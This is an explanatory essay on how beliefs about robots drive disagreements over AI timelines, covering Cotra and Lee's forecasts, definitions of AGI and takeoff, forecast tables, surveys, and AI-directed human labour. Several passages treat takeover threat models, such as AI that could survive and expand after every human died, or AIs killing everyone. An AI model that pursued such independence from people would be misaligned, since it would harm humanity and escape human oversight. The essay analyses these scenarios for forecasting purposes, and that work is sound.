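# Robotics takeoff and disagreements over AI timelines

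## What robotics takeoff means and why forecasters argue about it

Robotics takeoff is the rise of robots from minor tools to a large share of the world's physical labour. It would come from robots that can do more jobs, factories that make more robots, and robots doing part of the work in those factories. In 2023 people still used robots mostly for "dull, dirty, or dangerous tasks", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023). Much of the interest in a larger role for robots comes from AI forecasters. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone is called a timeline. Two people with the same timeline for AI that does most desk work can differ by decades on when AI will change mines, farms and building sites.

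*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, features Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. They discuss when AI systems, together with the factories, mines and robots that support them, could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty. Yet by Cotra's account, Lee had already written on Twitter that it would not surprise him if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubted that there would be enough robot bodies for it to operate. Their views about AI's cognitive abilities are therefore fairly compatible, but their median forecasts are at least forty years apart,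 and they spend much of the interview discussing hands, batteries, repair bills and factory output.

### Timelines, AGI and takeoff

Some disagreements of this kind are about what words mean. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described a panel in New York whose moderator defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands. Eight then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them on how both could be true, they backed away from the moderator's definition and suggested that AGI more or less existed already.

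Definitions of AGI differ on whether it needs a body. OpenAI's definition, as Cotra quotes it, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves the question open, since much valuable work is physical. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. A question about "general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus requires the system to be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable actuators and written instructions. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give different years for AGI because they are using different definitions.

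From here on, AGI means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer. That includes a structural engineer's calculations but not pouring the concrete, so AGI in this sense could arrive even if there were no useful robots.

Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, describes AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He complains that most people who meet the phrase picture something much milder, like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. To show the scale he means, he charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or either world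 war. It is hard to see how AI could have effects that large if farming, construction and manufacturing stayed much the same, though the change need not begin with robots.

Takeoff is the period of accelerating change after a stated AI milestone, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in 2014, the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra objects in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that both of those points are hard to define, and proposes measuring progress in the outside world instead. She imagines AI that could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "about one" expects no takeoff,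 while someone who answers "hundreds" expects an extremely fast one.

The date of transformative AI is roughly the date of AGI plus the length of the takeoff. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very early but think AI will then take a very long time to transform the real world. People who argue only about AGI dates would not discover that difference. The two terms are not quite independent, because, as Cotra notes, people who expect a slow takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for AGI.

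### Whether robots are a crux

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calls robotics takeoff dynamics "a key crux in timeline disagreements". The note says that the physical economy is large and that much of it still runs on human labour, though most discussion of AI and productivity concerns knowledge work. It argues that if AI and robots could replace most skilled human labour, automated factories could build more factories, and a shortage of workers would no longer hold back rapid industrial growth as it has in the past. The researchers Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. The note singles out robots because it is unclear how quickly such effects would arrive, how far they would go and which countries would capture the gains.

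That judgement is plausible, but Coefficient Giving does not back it with a survey of forecasters or a calculation of how much beliefs about robots change anyone's predicted dates. In the note, Coefficient Giving calls for researchers to enter a neglected field and says that hardly anyone has studied what roboticists' findings imply for the speed of takeoff.

An exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts shows that people can hold the assumption without strong support. The newsletter's author wrote that once AI can handle most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most". A reader asked how plausible this was, given that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that depend on physical labour. The author gave three reasons, while conceding that all of it was "handwaving": robot software was improving through the same methods that had worked for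 language models, AI able to do knowledge work would speed up robotics research, and investors would invest heavily once the goal looked close.

*Crux*, a glossary entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the forum LessWrong, defines a crux for a belief as another belief such that changing one's mind about it would also change one's mind a lot about the first. In the entry's example, a crux for the belief that it is raining might be "I'm outdoors and can see and feel lots of water falling", since a person who discovered that this was false would have far less reason to believe it was raining.

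The definition lets us test how much a person's forecast depends on robots, by changing only their beliefs about robots and seeing how far the date moves. Robots are a crux for that person if the date moves by decades, but a detail if it moves by a year.

Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong and that AI could manage without people relatively soon. Stagnation in general-purpose robotics would push Cotra's dates back, but only along what she calls the robot path. She also takes seriously the possibility that very advanced AI would skip conventional robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Even an excellent robot would presumably do less to change the forecast of anyone persuaded by AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, which argues that economic effects depend on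 adoption and that adoption takes decades.

Two people's forecasts can both depend heavily on robots, but if the two hold the same beliefs about robots, those beliefs explain none of the gap between their dates. To estimate how much of the forty-year gap between Lee and Cotra comes from robots, we can imagine Lee adopting all of Cotra's beliefs about robots while keeping his other views. Probably not all of the gap would disappear, because Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten know-how that keeps a chip factory running, and even a perfect mechanical hand wouldn't remove that doubt. It is also hard to change only his beliefs about robots, since someone who comes to expect capable robots next year will usually have revised some opinion about AI along the way.

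Argument has done little to settle the general dispute over fast and slow change. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that each camp relies on a simple reading of history. The slower camp looks at the past 100 to 150 years, when electricity, television and the computer arrived while growth in the leading economies stayed near 2% a year. The faster camp looks at the past ten thousand years, over which growth sped up many times. The slower camp thinks people have always announced revolutions and forgotten the obstacles. The faster camp thinks sceptics always assume there will be bottlenecks, and that the ones they name might lower peak growth but still leave it far above 2%. Cotra, who says she leans towards the faster camp, would like the debate to rest more on near-term observations. The narrower question about robots suits that approach, because people can count robots, time them and track their prices.

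### The parts of a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and then does it. Robots are made of ordinary materials and parts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares those of a human-shaped robot to those of a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The sensors include cameras, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and sometimes pads that register contact. A computer turns their signals into commands, and actuators turn the commands into movement or force. A typical actuator is an electric motor in a joint, though some machines use fluid under pressure. An arm usually ends in a gripper or a hand.

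These parts work in a loop. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. A robot picking up an egg closes its fingers slightly, senses the contact and corrects its grip, repeating this many times before lifting the egg. Mistakes in this loop can be serious. The roboticist Ryan Julian says in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that "physics is unforgiving," and the research firm SemiAnalysis points out that robots create value through actions that often cannot be undone, whereas a bad paragraph can be deleted.

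Roboticists distinguish manipulation, or handling objects, from moving around. As Lee understands it, dancing is fairly easy for a robot, though hard for many people, while picking something up without crushing it is hard because the robot must apply exactly the right force. The human hand does this with many touch sensors and a wide range of fine movements. So a robot that can cross a warehouse may still be unable to unpack the boxes in it.

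Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery. Teleoperation matters for forecasting because it pairs a human brain with a mechanical body. If a skilled operator can do a job through a robot, the body is good enough for that job and what is missing is automatic control. A failure is weaker evidence about the body, because the cause may be the operator's poor view or lack of touch. Cotra asks whether today's humanoids are of little use because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". She leans towards brains, while Lee sees serious shortcomings in the bodies.

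For decades, engineers had to program every motion of an industrial arm in advance, which was expensive, because the arm could not see. A robot foundation model replaces much of that work. It is a large neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers first train it on broad data, then adapt it to control robots on particular tasks. The training data can include recordings of people teleoperating robots. One common design, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements.

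Robotics takeoff does not require humanoids, which are robots with roughly the human body plan. The workforce Binder imagines is mostly industrial: fixed arms in factories, self-driving cranes and diggers, and large and small wheeled or tracked machines with arms, in workplaces redesigned around machines. Lee also expects specialised machines to be cheaper for most tasks, which is why he watches humanoids. A bolted-down robot that does 99% of a job still needs someone to bring it parts and repair it, so he thinks removing people altogether would require a machine that can take a person's place.

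### Capability, production and feedback

"How fast will robots take off?" contains three questions, and a forecaster needs an answer to each.

Capability is whether a robot can do a given job. A single success on video does not prove that it can. SemiAnalysis grades robots by commercial viability, which requires a robot first to be reliable and then to do enough work to justify its cost.

The stock of robots at work depends on yearly production and how long each robot lasts. If factories make a steady 10,000 robots a year and each lasts one year, the stock never exceeds about 10,000. If each lasts ten years, the stock levels off near 100,000.

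Feedback refers to whether robots speed up the production of more robots. Suppose a plant with 1,000 human workers makes 10,000 robots a year. If those robots can only stack shelves, a second plant needs another 1,000 people. But if each robot can replace one plant worker, a year's output could staff ten more plants, provided the buildings, machine tools and parts are available. Feedback therefore depends on how well robots can do jobs in factories, mines and construction, so robots could transform housework without creating much feedback.

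A person can be optimistic about one of these variables and pessimistic about another, as Lee is. Cotra asked him to imagine robot bodies as good as human ones, with production doubling every year from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, and asked whether it would be right to extrapolate that trend. Lee mostly agreed about manufacturing. He said that once production has begun to scale up, it is "a very predictable thing", with a calculable fall in cost at each doubling. He is pessimistic about capability, above all durability, because a robot that goes back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor will not pay for itself, however many the factory can make. He thinks very cheap and reliable humanoids with "crappy hands" could still do most tasks, though people might have to fit machines with bigger knobs.

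## Which AI milestones depend on robots

Slow progress in robotics would delay some AI milestones by decades and others hardly at all. AI that takes over AI research needs to do almost no physical work, whereas AI that could outlive humanity would need mines, power stations and machines to run them. Two forecasts that are decades apart may therefore be about different milestones.

### Five milestones, from least to most physical work

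AI researchers do nearly all their work through computers, writing code, running experiments in data centres and studying the results. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three stages by which AI could take over a field like this, defined by what would happen to the field's output if people stopped working in it. In every major sector today, output would fall to zero. Without farmers, for example, tractors would sit idle. A field reaches "adequacy" when the machines could make some progress alone, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Slow progress in robotics could delay these stages only indirectly, if research needed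 more chips and electricity than human builders could supply.

The same goes for AGI, which by definition involves only remote work, though it may need far more hardware. In a 2025 essay, the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. For his estimate for twenty years ahead, he assumed annual data-centre spending of $10 trillion, about a hundred times what the world spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. People can build data centres without robots, but at that scale a shortage of electricians could delay AGI.

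Explosive growth, which forecasters often define as world output rising by more than 30% a year, depends much more on robots. Erdil cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. The other 54% goes to jobs that must be done in person. If AGI did all the remote work and every displaced worker took an in-person job, the in-person workforce, measured by wages, would see a one-time increase of about 85%. That increase could support 30% annual growth for a little over two years. Better tools and designs would extend that period, while the difficulty of retraining office workers for physical jobs would shorten it. If robots arrive slowly, a burst of very fast growth might therefore still be possible, but it would be hard to sustain. Forecasters disagree enormously about growth in any case. On 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said that informed views of AGI's peak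 effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year.

Automating all labour means automating roofing, surgery and childcare as well as desk work, so slow progress in robotics delays this milestone until robots can do the hardest physical job.

Self-sufficient AI, the milestone that Cotra and Lee argued about, needs a whole industrial base that runs without people. Cotra lists some of the work in Planned Obsolescence. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair the electricity supply and the buildings that house their chips. To expand, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Eventually they would also need to find new raw materials and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the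 world, and AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

Self-sufficient AI requires fewer skills than automating all labour, since the AIs would not need hairdressers or waiters. But the machines must already be built and in place. If everyone died while people were still running the power stations, AI that could in principle replace them might not build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra welcomes this dependence on deployment. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She writes that people who reject this forecast have a real disagreement with her about the future.

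In their interview, Cotra and Lee considered an easier version of the milestone, in which an AI population still relies on people for unskilled physical work and directs them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, because the odd jobs that machines cannot finish are scattered across every mine, forest and telephone pole in the world. He did not know whether that meant millions of people or hundreds of millions. He agreed that AI could in theory run such a society "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything cost-effectively.

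### Short AGI timelines and slow physical change

Cotra expects a much shorter wait. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform every human expert at remote tasks in the early 2030s, and that "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years" after that, it could control enough machinery to do all the work of making more AI. People would at first supply the labour to build that machinery.

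She suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI disagree with her mainly about what happens after AGI. In Planned Obsolescence, she applies her measure, years of physical progress per calendar year, to three views of what would follow if AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028.

In the fast case, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly more capable than people, while physical technology barely changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI develops things that would have taken human scientists centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. In the slow case, AI also improves AI, but the loop has to include the physical work of making chips and everything they depend on. Change is more gradual, and people would see signs of it in the physical world before AI could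 fully replace scientists. The world would still become unrecognisable in a matter of years. In the third case, there is no takeoff, and automated science speeds up research modestly or merely prevents a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

Robots matter most in a slow takeoff, where the pace depends on how quickly physical work is automated. In a fast takeoff, an AI that could invent nanotechnology in weeks would have little need to wait for better humanoid robots. People who expect no takeoff might not change their minds if good robots arrived, since they could see them as one more invention that leaves growth near its usual rate.

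### What the forecasters say

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts some of the earliest dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers without any humans than the best human researchers without any AI. The second is AI that can automate all white-collar work. Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The table compares their forecasts with those of Cotra and Lee.

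| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Does it need robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, in Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No |
| The same | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Kokotajlo, talking to Patel, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No |
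| Erdil, talking to Patel, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | No |
| Erdil, 2025 | All remote work | 30% within 10 years, median about 20 years | No |
| Erdil, talking to Patel, November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median 2040 | Yes, if it includes physical work |
| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | AI better than any human expert at remote tasks | Probably early 2030s | No |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, early 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | Yes, or some substitute |
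| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | Yes |

All the dates before 2030 are for milestones that need no robots. Someone could therefore accept both Lee's forecast of fifty years and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027, because they are for different milestones.

When forecasters use the same milestone, robots explain only some of their disagreements. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ over whether a fixed supply of chips is enough for AI to improve itself very quickly, which has little to do with robots. Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same thing, and robots account for a good part of the gap between them. Cotra allows a year or two for it after AI surpasses human experts, whereas Lee allows a decade or more after AI could run a society with humans doing the physical work.

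Erdil's dates have moved earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. In 2025 his median date for automating remote work alone was about 2045, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely. Patel's summary of the 2026 debate puts Erdil's date for "full automation" at 2040 but doesn't define the term. If it now includes physical work such as plumbing and farming, Erdil has moved by much more than five years. He also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to use robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

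The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times in 2026, mostly because of evidence about software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the project inferred from METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress that AI was already speeding up AI progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of that at under 4%.

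Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their model also leaves out the automation of hardware research, and correcting for this makes their forecast takeoff faster. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Lifland shortened the takeoff to allow for AI doing hardware research, making hardware and automating the wider economy. Halstead thought that including hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely". They treat physical automation as a second source of acceleration in case the software feedback loop turns out to be weak, so slow robots would mainly lengthen the scenarios that were already slow.

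### One robot factor among ten

Some forecasters have estimated a separate probability for robots. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an essay contest on the probability that, by 2043, AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten events that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

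They gave 60% to inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% to AI learning faster than people do, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, 60% to cheap, good robots, and 46% to a huge expansion of chip and power production. The rest were the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by delay that AI itself causes or advises (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by severe depressions (95%). The product is

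0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0040, or 0.4%.

If good robots were certain, the fourth probability would be 1 and the estimate would rise to about 0.67%. That is still under 1%, so the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on uncertainty about robots. If cheap computing were certain instead, the estimate would rise to 2.5%.

Robots matter more to someone who is optimistic about everything else. A reader in late 2026 might regard the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs as settled, and set those three probabilities to 1 while keeping the rest. The chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is then about 10% with the paper's figure for robots and 17% if robots are certain. If the other nine probabilities are each 95%, making robots certain raises the chance from 38% to 63%. As people become more confident about AI software, more of their remaining doubt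 is about things like robots.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover alternative routes, and that they adjusted each probability to assume the earlier steps had succeeded. The robot step may not be general enough, because AI might transform the economy without cheap robots. But the contest set a higher standard, which was AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, and no AI can do that without some kind of body.

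### Four extra years for robots

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett published a probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI, with only a 2% chance of it coming before 2030. A critic asked why the chance was so low, comparing it with the figure of about 28% from Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model with fairly aggressive settings. That model, then a common reference point, projects how much computing power AI will need, how quickly investment and better software will supply it, and how much AI will speed up that process. Forecasters have since found other things to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project, for example, now relies mostly on measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers.

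Barnett answered that Davidson's model assumed no wars, regulation or coordinated delays. He also said that robots were unimpressive and that he found it hard to see them becoming extremely impressive in a few years. With his own assumptions about computing power, the model predicted growth of more than 30% a year starting in about 2032, and he had added roughly four years to account for robots.

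The critic replied that robots might not be needed. AI could improve its own algorithms and help design better chips, while existing chip factories switched to making AI chips. All this could happen inside a few companies, before anyone had good robots. Barnett raised his estimate for 2030 to 5%, "slightly in line with" the criticism, and later raised it to 7% and then 18%. The critic had also objected to his allowance for regulation and uncertainty, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the argument about robots.

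Barnett therefore expected robots to take years rather than decades. He had already taken into account that AI would only have to automate the bottlenecks in building more chip factories. Someone who thought those few jobs were as hard to automate as all the others would have added far more than four years.

Barnett later discussed timelines with Erdil for Epoch AI, the research group where both then worked. Their estimates of the time until milestones such as sustained economic growth above 5% differed by factors of two or three. They also debated whether AI would change the world mainly through superhuman researchers or through the automation of everyday mental and physical tasks.

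### The gap in the expert survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 of them in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The 69-year gap does not necessarily mean that they expect robots to lag that far behind thinking machines.

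The definitions do not support that reading. High-level machine intelligence means "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "every task" includes laying bricks. Full automation of labour means machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the date for full automation of labour is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions excluded deployment.

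Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs, which also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. They suspect that wording is at least partly responsible. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought difficult physical jobs to mind, so beliefs about robots could have influenced the answers, but the survey cannot separate this from the other effects of the wording. Those effects can be large. People who were asked for the year when machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away on average, while the answers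 of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

Another answer in the survey fits Cotra's suspicion better. The median respondent saw only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but an 80% chance within thirty. These researchers seem to expect a long takeoff. A shortage of robots might be the reason, but poor robot skills cannot be, because machines at that point could already do every physical task cheaply.

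A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers April and May 2026 and defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. That is slightly later than the older survey's 2047, which was for a milestone that included physical work. If the need for robots were the main reason experts' dates are not earlier, we might expect a milestone without robots to come much sooner. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so this is weak evidence. A better test would give half of one group a definition that includes physical work and the other half one that does not.

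### Adding a robot delay to one AGI date

Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2030, but one thinks it will take two more years to get enough capable robots for all physical work, and the other thinks it will take twenty. Suppose also that explosive growth can begin halfway through this delay, once robots have taken over the worst bottlenecks. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Milestone | Two-year robot delay | Twenty-year robot delay |
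|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 2030 or earlier | 2030 or earlier |
| All remote work (AGI) | 2030 | 2030 |
| Explosive growth | 2031 | 2040 |
| All labour | 2032 | 2050 |
| Self-sufficient AI | 2032 | 2050 |

The two forecasters agree completely about AGI, but their forecasts for self-sufficient AI are 18 years apart, entirely because they disagree about robots.

The table assumes that the wait for robots starts when AGI arrives. Robots might instead improve independently of AGI and be ready in 2050. Self-sufficient AI would then arrive in 2050 whether AGI came in 2030 or 2040, so debating when AGI will arrive would not help us predict that date. Cotra's ten-year forecast is in between, assuming that companies will automate physical and mental work in parallel and that more intelligent AI will speed up both.

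The forecast also depends on how likely AI is to become self-sufficient without robots. Suppose the second forecaster gives a 40% chance that some other technology makes AI self-sufficient in 2030, and a 60% chance that AI needs robots and becomes self-sufficient in 2050. The median date is then 2050. If the chances are reversed, the median falls to 2030, although the average date moves only four years, from 2042 to 2038.

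## Whether large physical effects need robots at all

Robots would matter much less to disagreements over AI timelines if AI could transform the physical world without them. It might do so by telling people what to do, or by designing very small or partly biological machines that multiply faster than robots could.

### People as hands for an AI

Some descriptions of advanced AI assume that it will act through people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists giving directions to humans and ordering materials among the things "powerful AI" could do.

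On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman described how AI might direct human workers in a factory. An untrained worker wears a smartphone on a headset, and an AI watches, listens and coaches each movement. Shulman thinks this would help even in advanced factories, because workers there spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If the AI did that, the worker would only have to do the physical work.

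Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. As well as coaching individuals, they expect AI to use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and to coordinate large projects by tracking everyone in real time. They multiply three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

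which they round down to about 10. None of this requires better robots, so they expect it to come before robot factories.

The first factor comes partly from US labourers' wages, which run from $13 to $26 an hour, and partly from studies of how output varies among workers in the same firm. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, the standard deviation was about a fifth of average output. If output is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 740, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. A factor of two would therefore require AI to make the typical worker slightly more productive than today's best workers. That seems optimistic for a job like roofing, where speed depends partly on strength, balance and years of practice.

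David Manheim, another researcher, objected that the estimate could be much too low because it assumes a normal distribution, which rules out a fat-tailed one where a few people are many times better than average. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find normally distributed output, even with objective measures, though they may miss things like a worker's effect on team morale. Manheim answered that counting items, such as the dishes a cook prepares, misses differences in quality, consistency and the ability to scale up. Another participant doubted that manual workers already in the top 10% could improve massively in quality or consistency, and asked for evidence of fat tails. Manheim had none, and argued that the data people collect would not show fat tails.

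Todd's own evidence suggests the factor could be larger than two. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review by Todd and Max Daniel, found that in many ordinary jobs the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%, which makes the top 1% three to four times as productive as the average worker. If AI could bring everyone up to that level, Davidson and Hadshar's product would be 18 to 24 instead of 12. However, some of those workers may have been lucky, which AI can't teach others to be.

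The review also describes a mechanism that supports Manheim. In "o-ring production", named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, a job succeeds only if every step goes right. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 500-step job without a mistake 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 61%, about ninety times as high. Most factories catch and repair mistakes, so the real difference is usually much smaller. Also, a fat tail would raise the estimate only if AI could pass on what makes the best workers so good, and instructions through an earpiece can't give a welder steady hands.

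The second factor, better-run firms, is probably the weakest. Davidson and Hadshar use studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. They use two standard deviations rather than three because AI without robots would be slow to improve firms' equipment. But some of the best firms' advantage probably comes from better workers, which the first factor already includes, and some comes from better machines.

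The third factor is more plausible in rich countries. For the US, it is close to the 85% increase in in-person labour that Erdil's figures imply. Binder also thinks more people might crowd into factories during an AI investment boom. Countries where most people already do manual work have far fewer office workers to move into it.

New workers also need tools and somewhere to work. In a common economic model, output is proportional to K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is the amount of labour. Doubling both the number of workers and their quality multiplies L by four, but if K stays the same, output rises by a factor of only 4^0.6, or about 2.3. With the threefold gain from better-run firms, output rises about sevenfold in total. Steelworks and chemical plants might gain less, since many already run day and night.

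The low ends of Davidson and Hadshar's ranges for workers and firms, 1.5 and 1.7, give a gain of about 2.5 times if nobody changes jobs. The high ends, 2 and 3.7, give about 15 times if the manual workforce doubles. Shulman reached a similar estimate, five to ten times, by comparing a worldwide average income of around $10,000 a year with the earnings of workers in rich countries. He called this a "naive view" because it ignores the time needed to build tools for the workers. A tenfold gain is therefore possible but closer to an optimistic estimate than a central one, at least until firms can add equipment.

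### Why the gain happens only once

A one-time tenfold gain in physical output is enough for nearly nine years of growth at 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, and a gain of 2.5 times is enough for about three and a half years. World output would grow that fast only if services kept up and workers in most countries took part. Davidson and Hadshar say AI direction could spread quickly in principle, but that the actual speed would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. Workers might also refuse to take direction from AI. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee said he hoped people would not put up with an AI telling them exactly what to do.

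Growth would then slow down, because factories can't produce more workers. Binder argues that the supply of workers is what limits investment today, since there is little point in building factories that nobody is available to staff. AI direction lets each person produce more, but raising and training another person still takes about two decades. Robots, however, can build more robots. Partial automation would raise the limit by letting people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, but it wouldn't remove it.

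The one-time gain could still help start a self-sustaining process. Shulman expects AI to use people's hands to build the first large generations of robots, after which human hands would matter much less. If he is right, AI-directed labour would make robots plentiful sooner, but it would not help much if nobody, including the AI, knew how to make a durable robot hand.

### Very small and biological machines

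In the other route, imagined by Cotra, superintelligent systems would direct people and robots in laboratory experiments until they had developed small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. The AI systems would need some people or robots at first, but perhaps only enough to staff some laboratories.

Small machines can take in materials faster relative to their mass. If a cube-shaped machine absorbs materials through its surface at a fixed rate per square centimetre, its intake grows with the square of its width, while its mass grows with the cube of its width. A machine one-tenth as wide can therefore take in its own mass ten times as fast. This advantage shrinks when the machines pile up and block one another's access to materials.

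Organisms show how fast copying can be. The figures below for bacteria and cyanobacteria are from Shulman, and those for fruit flies and rats are from Forethought.

| Organism | Time to double in good conditions | Main limitation as a model for industry |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | 20–60 minutes | Need a plentiful supply of ready-made food |
| Fast cyanobacteria | About a day | Run on sunlight, but are hard to supply with nutrients and extract from water |
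| Fruit flies | Days | Have brains, but are weak and can't follow complex instructions |
| Rats | About six weeks | Stronger and cleverer, but still can't build machines |

At 29°C, a fruit fly egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar base their fruit fly figure on these rates, estimating that one pair could become about 200 adults in roughly eight days. Even at the rats' rate, a population would grow about 400-fold in a year if it had enough food and space.

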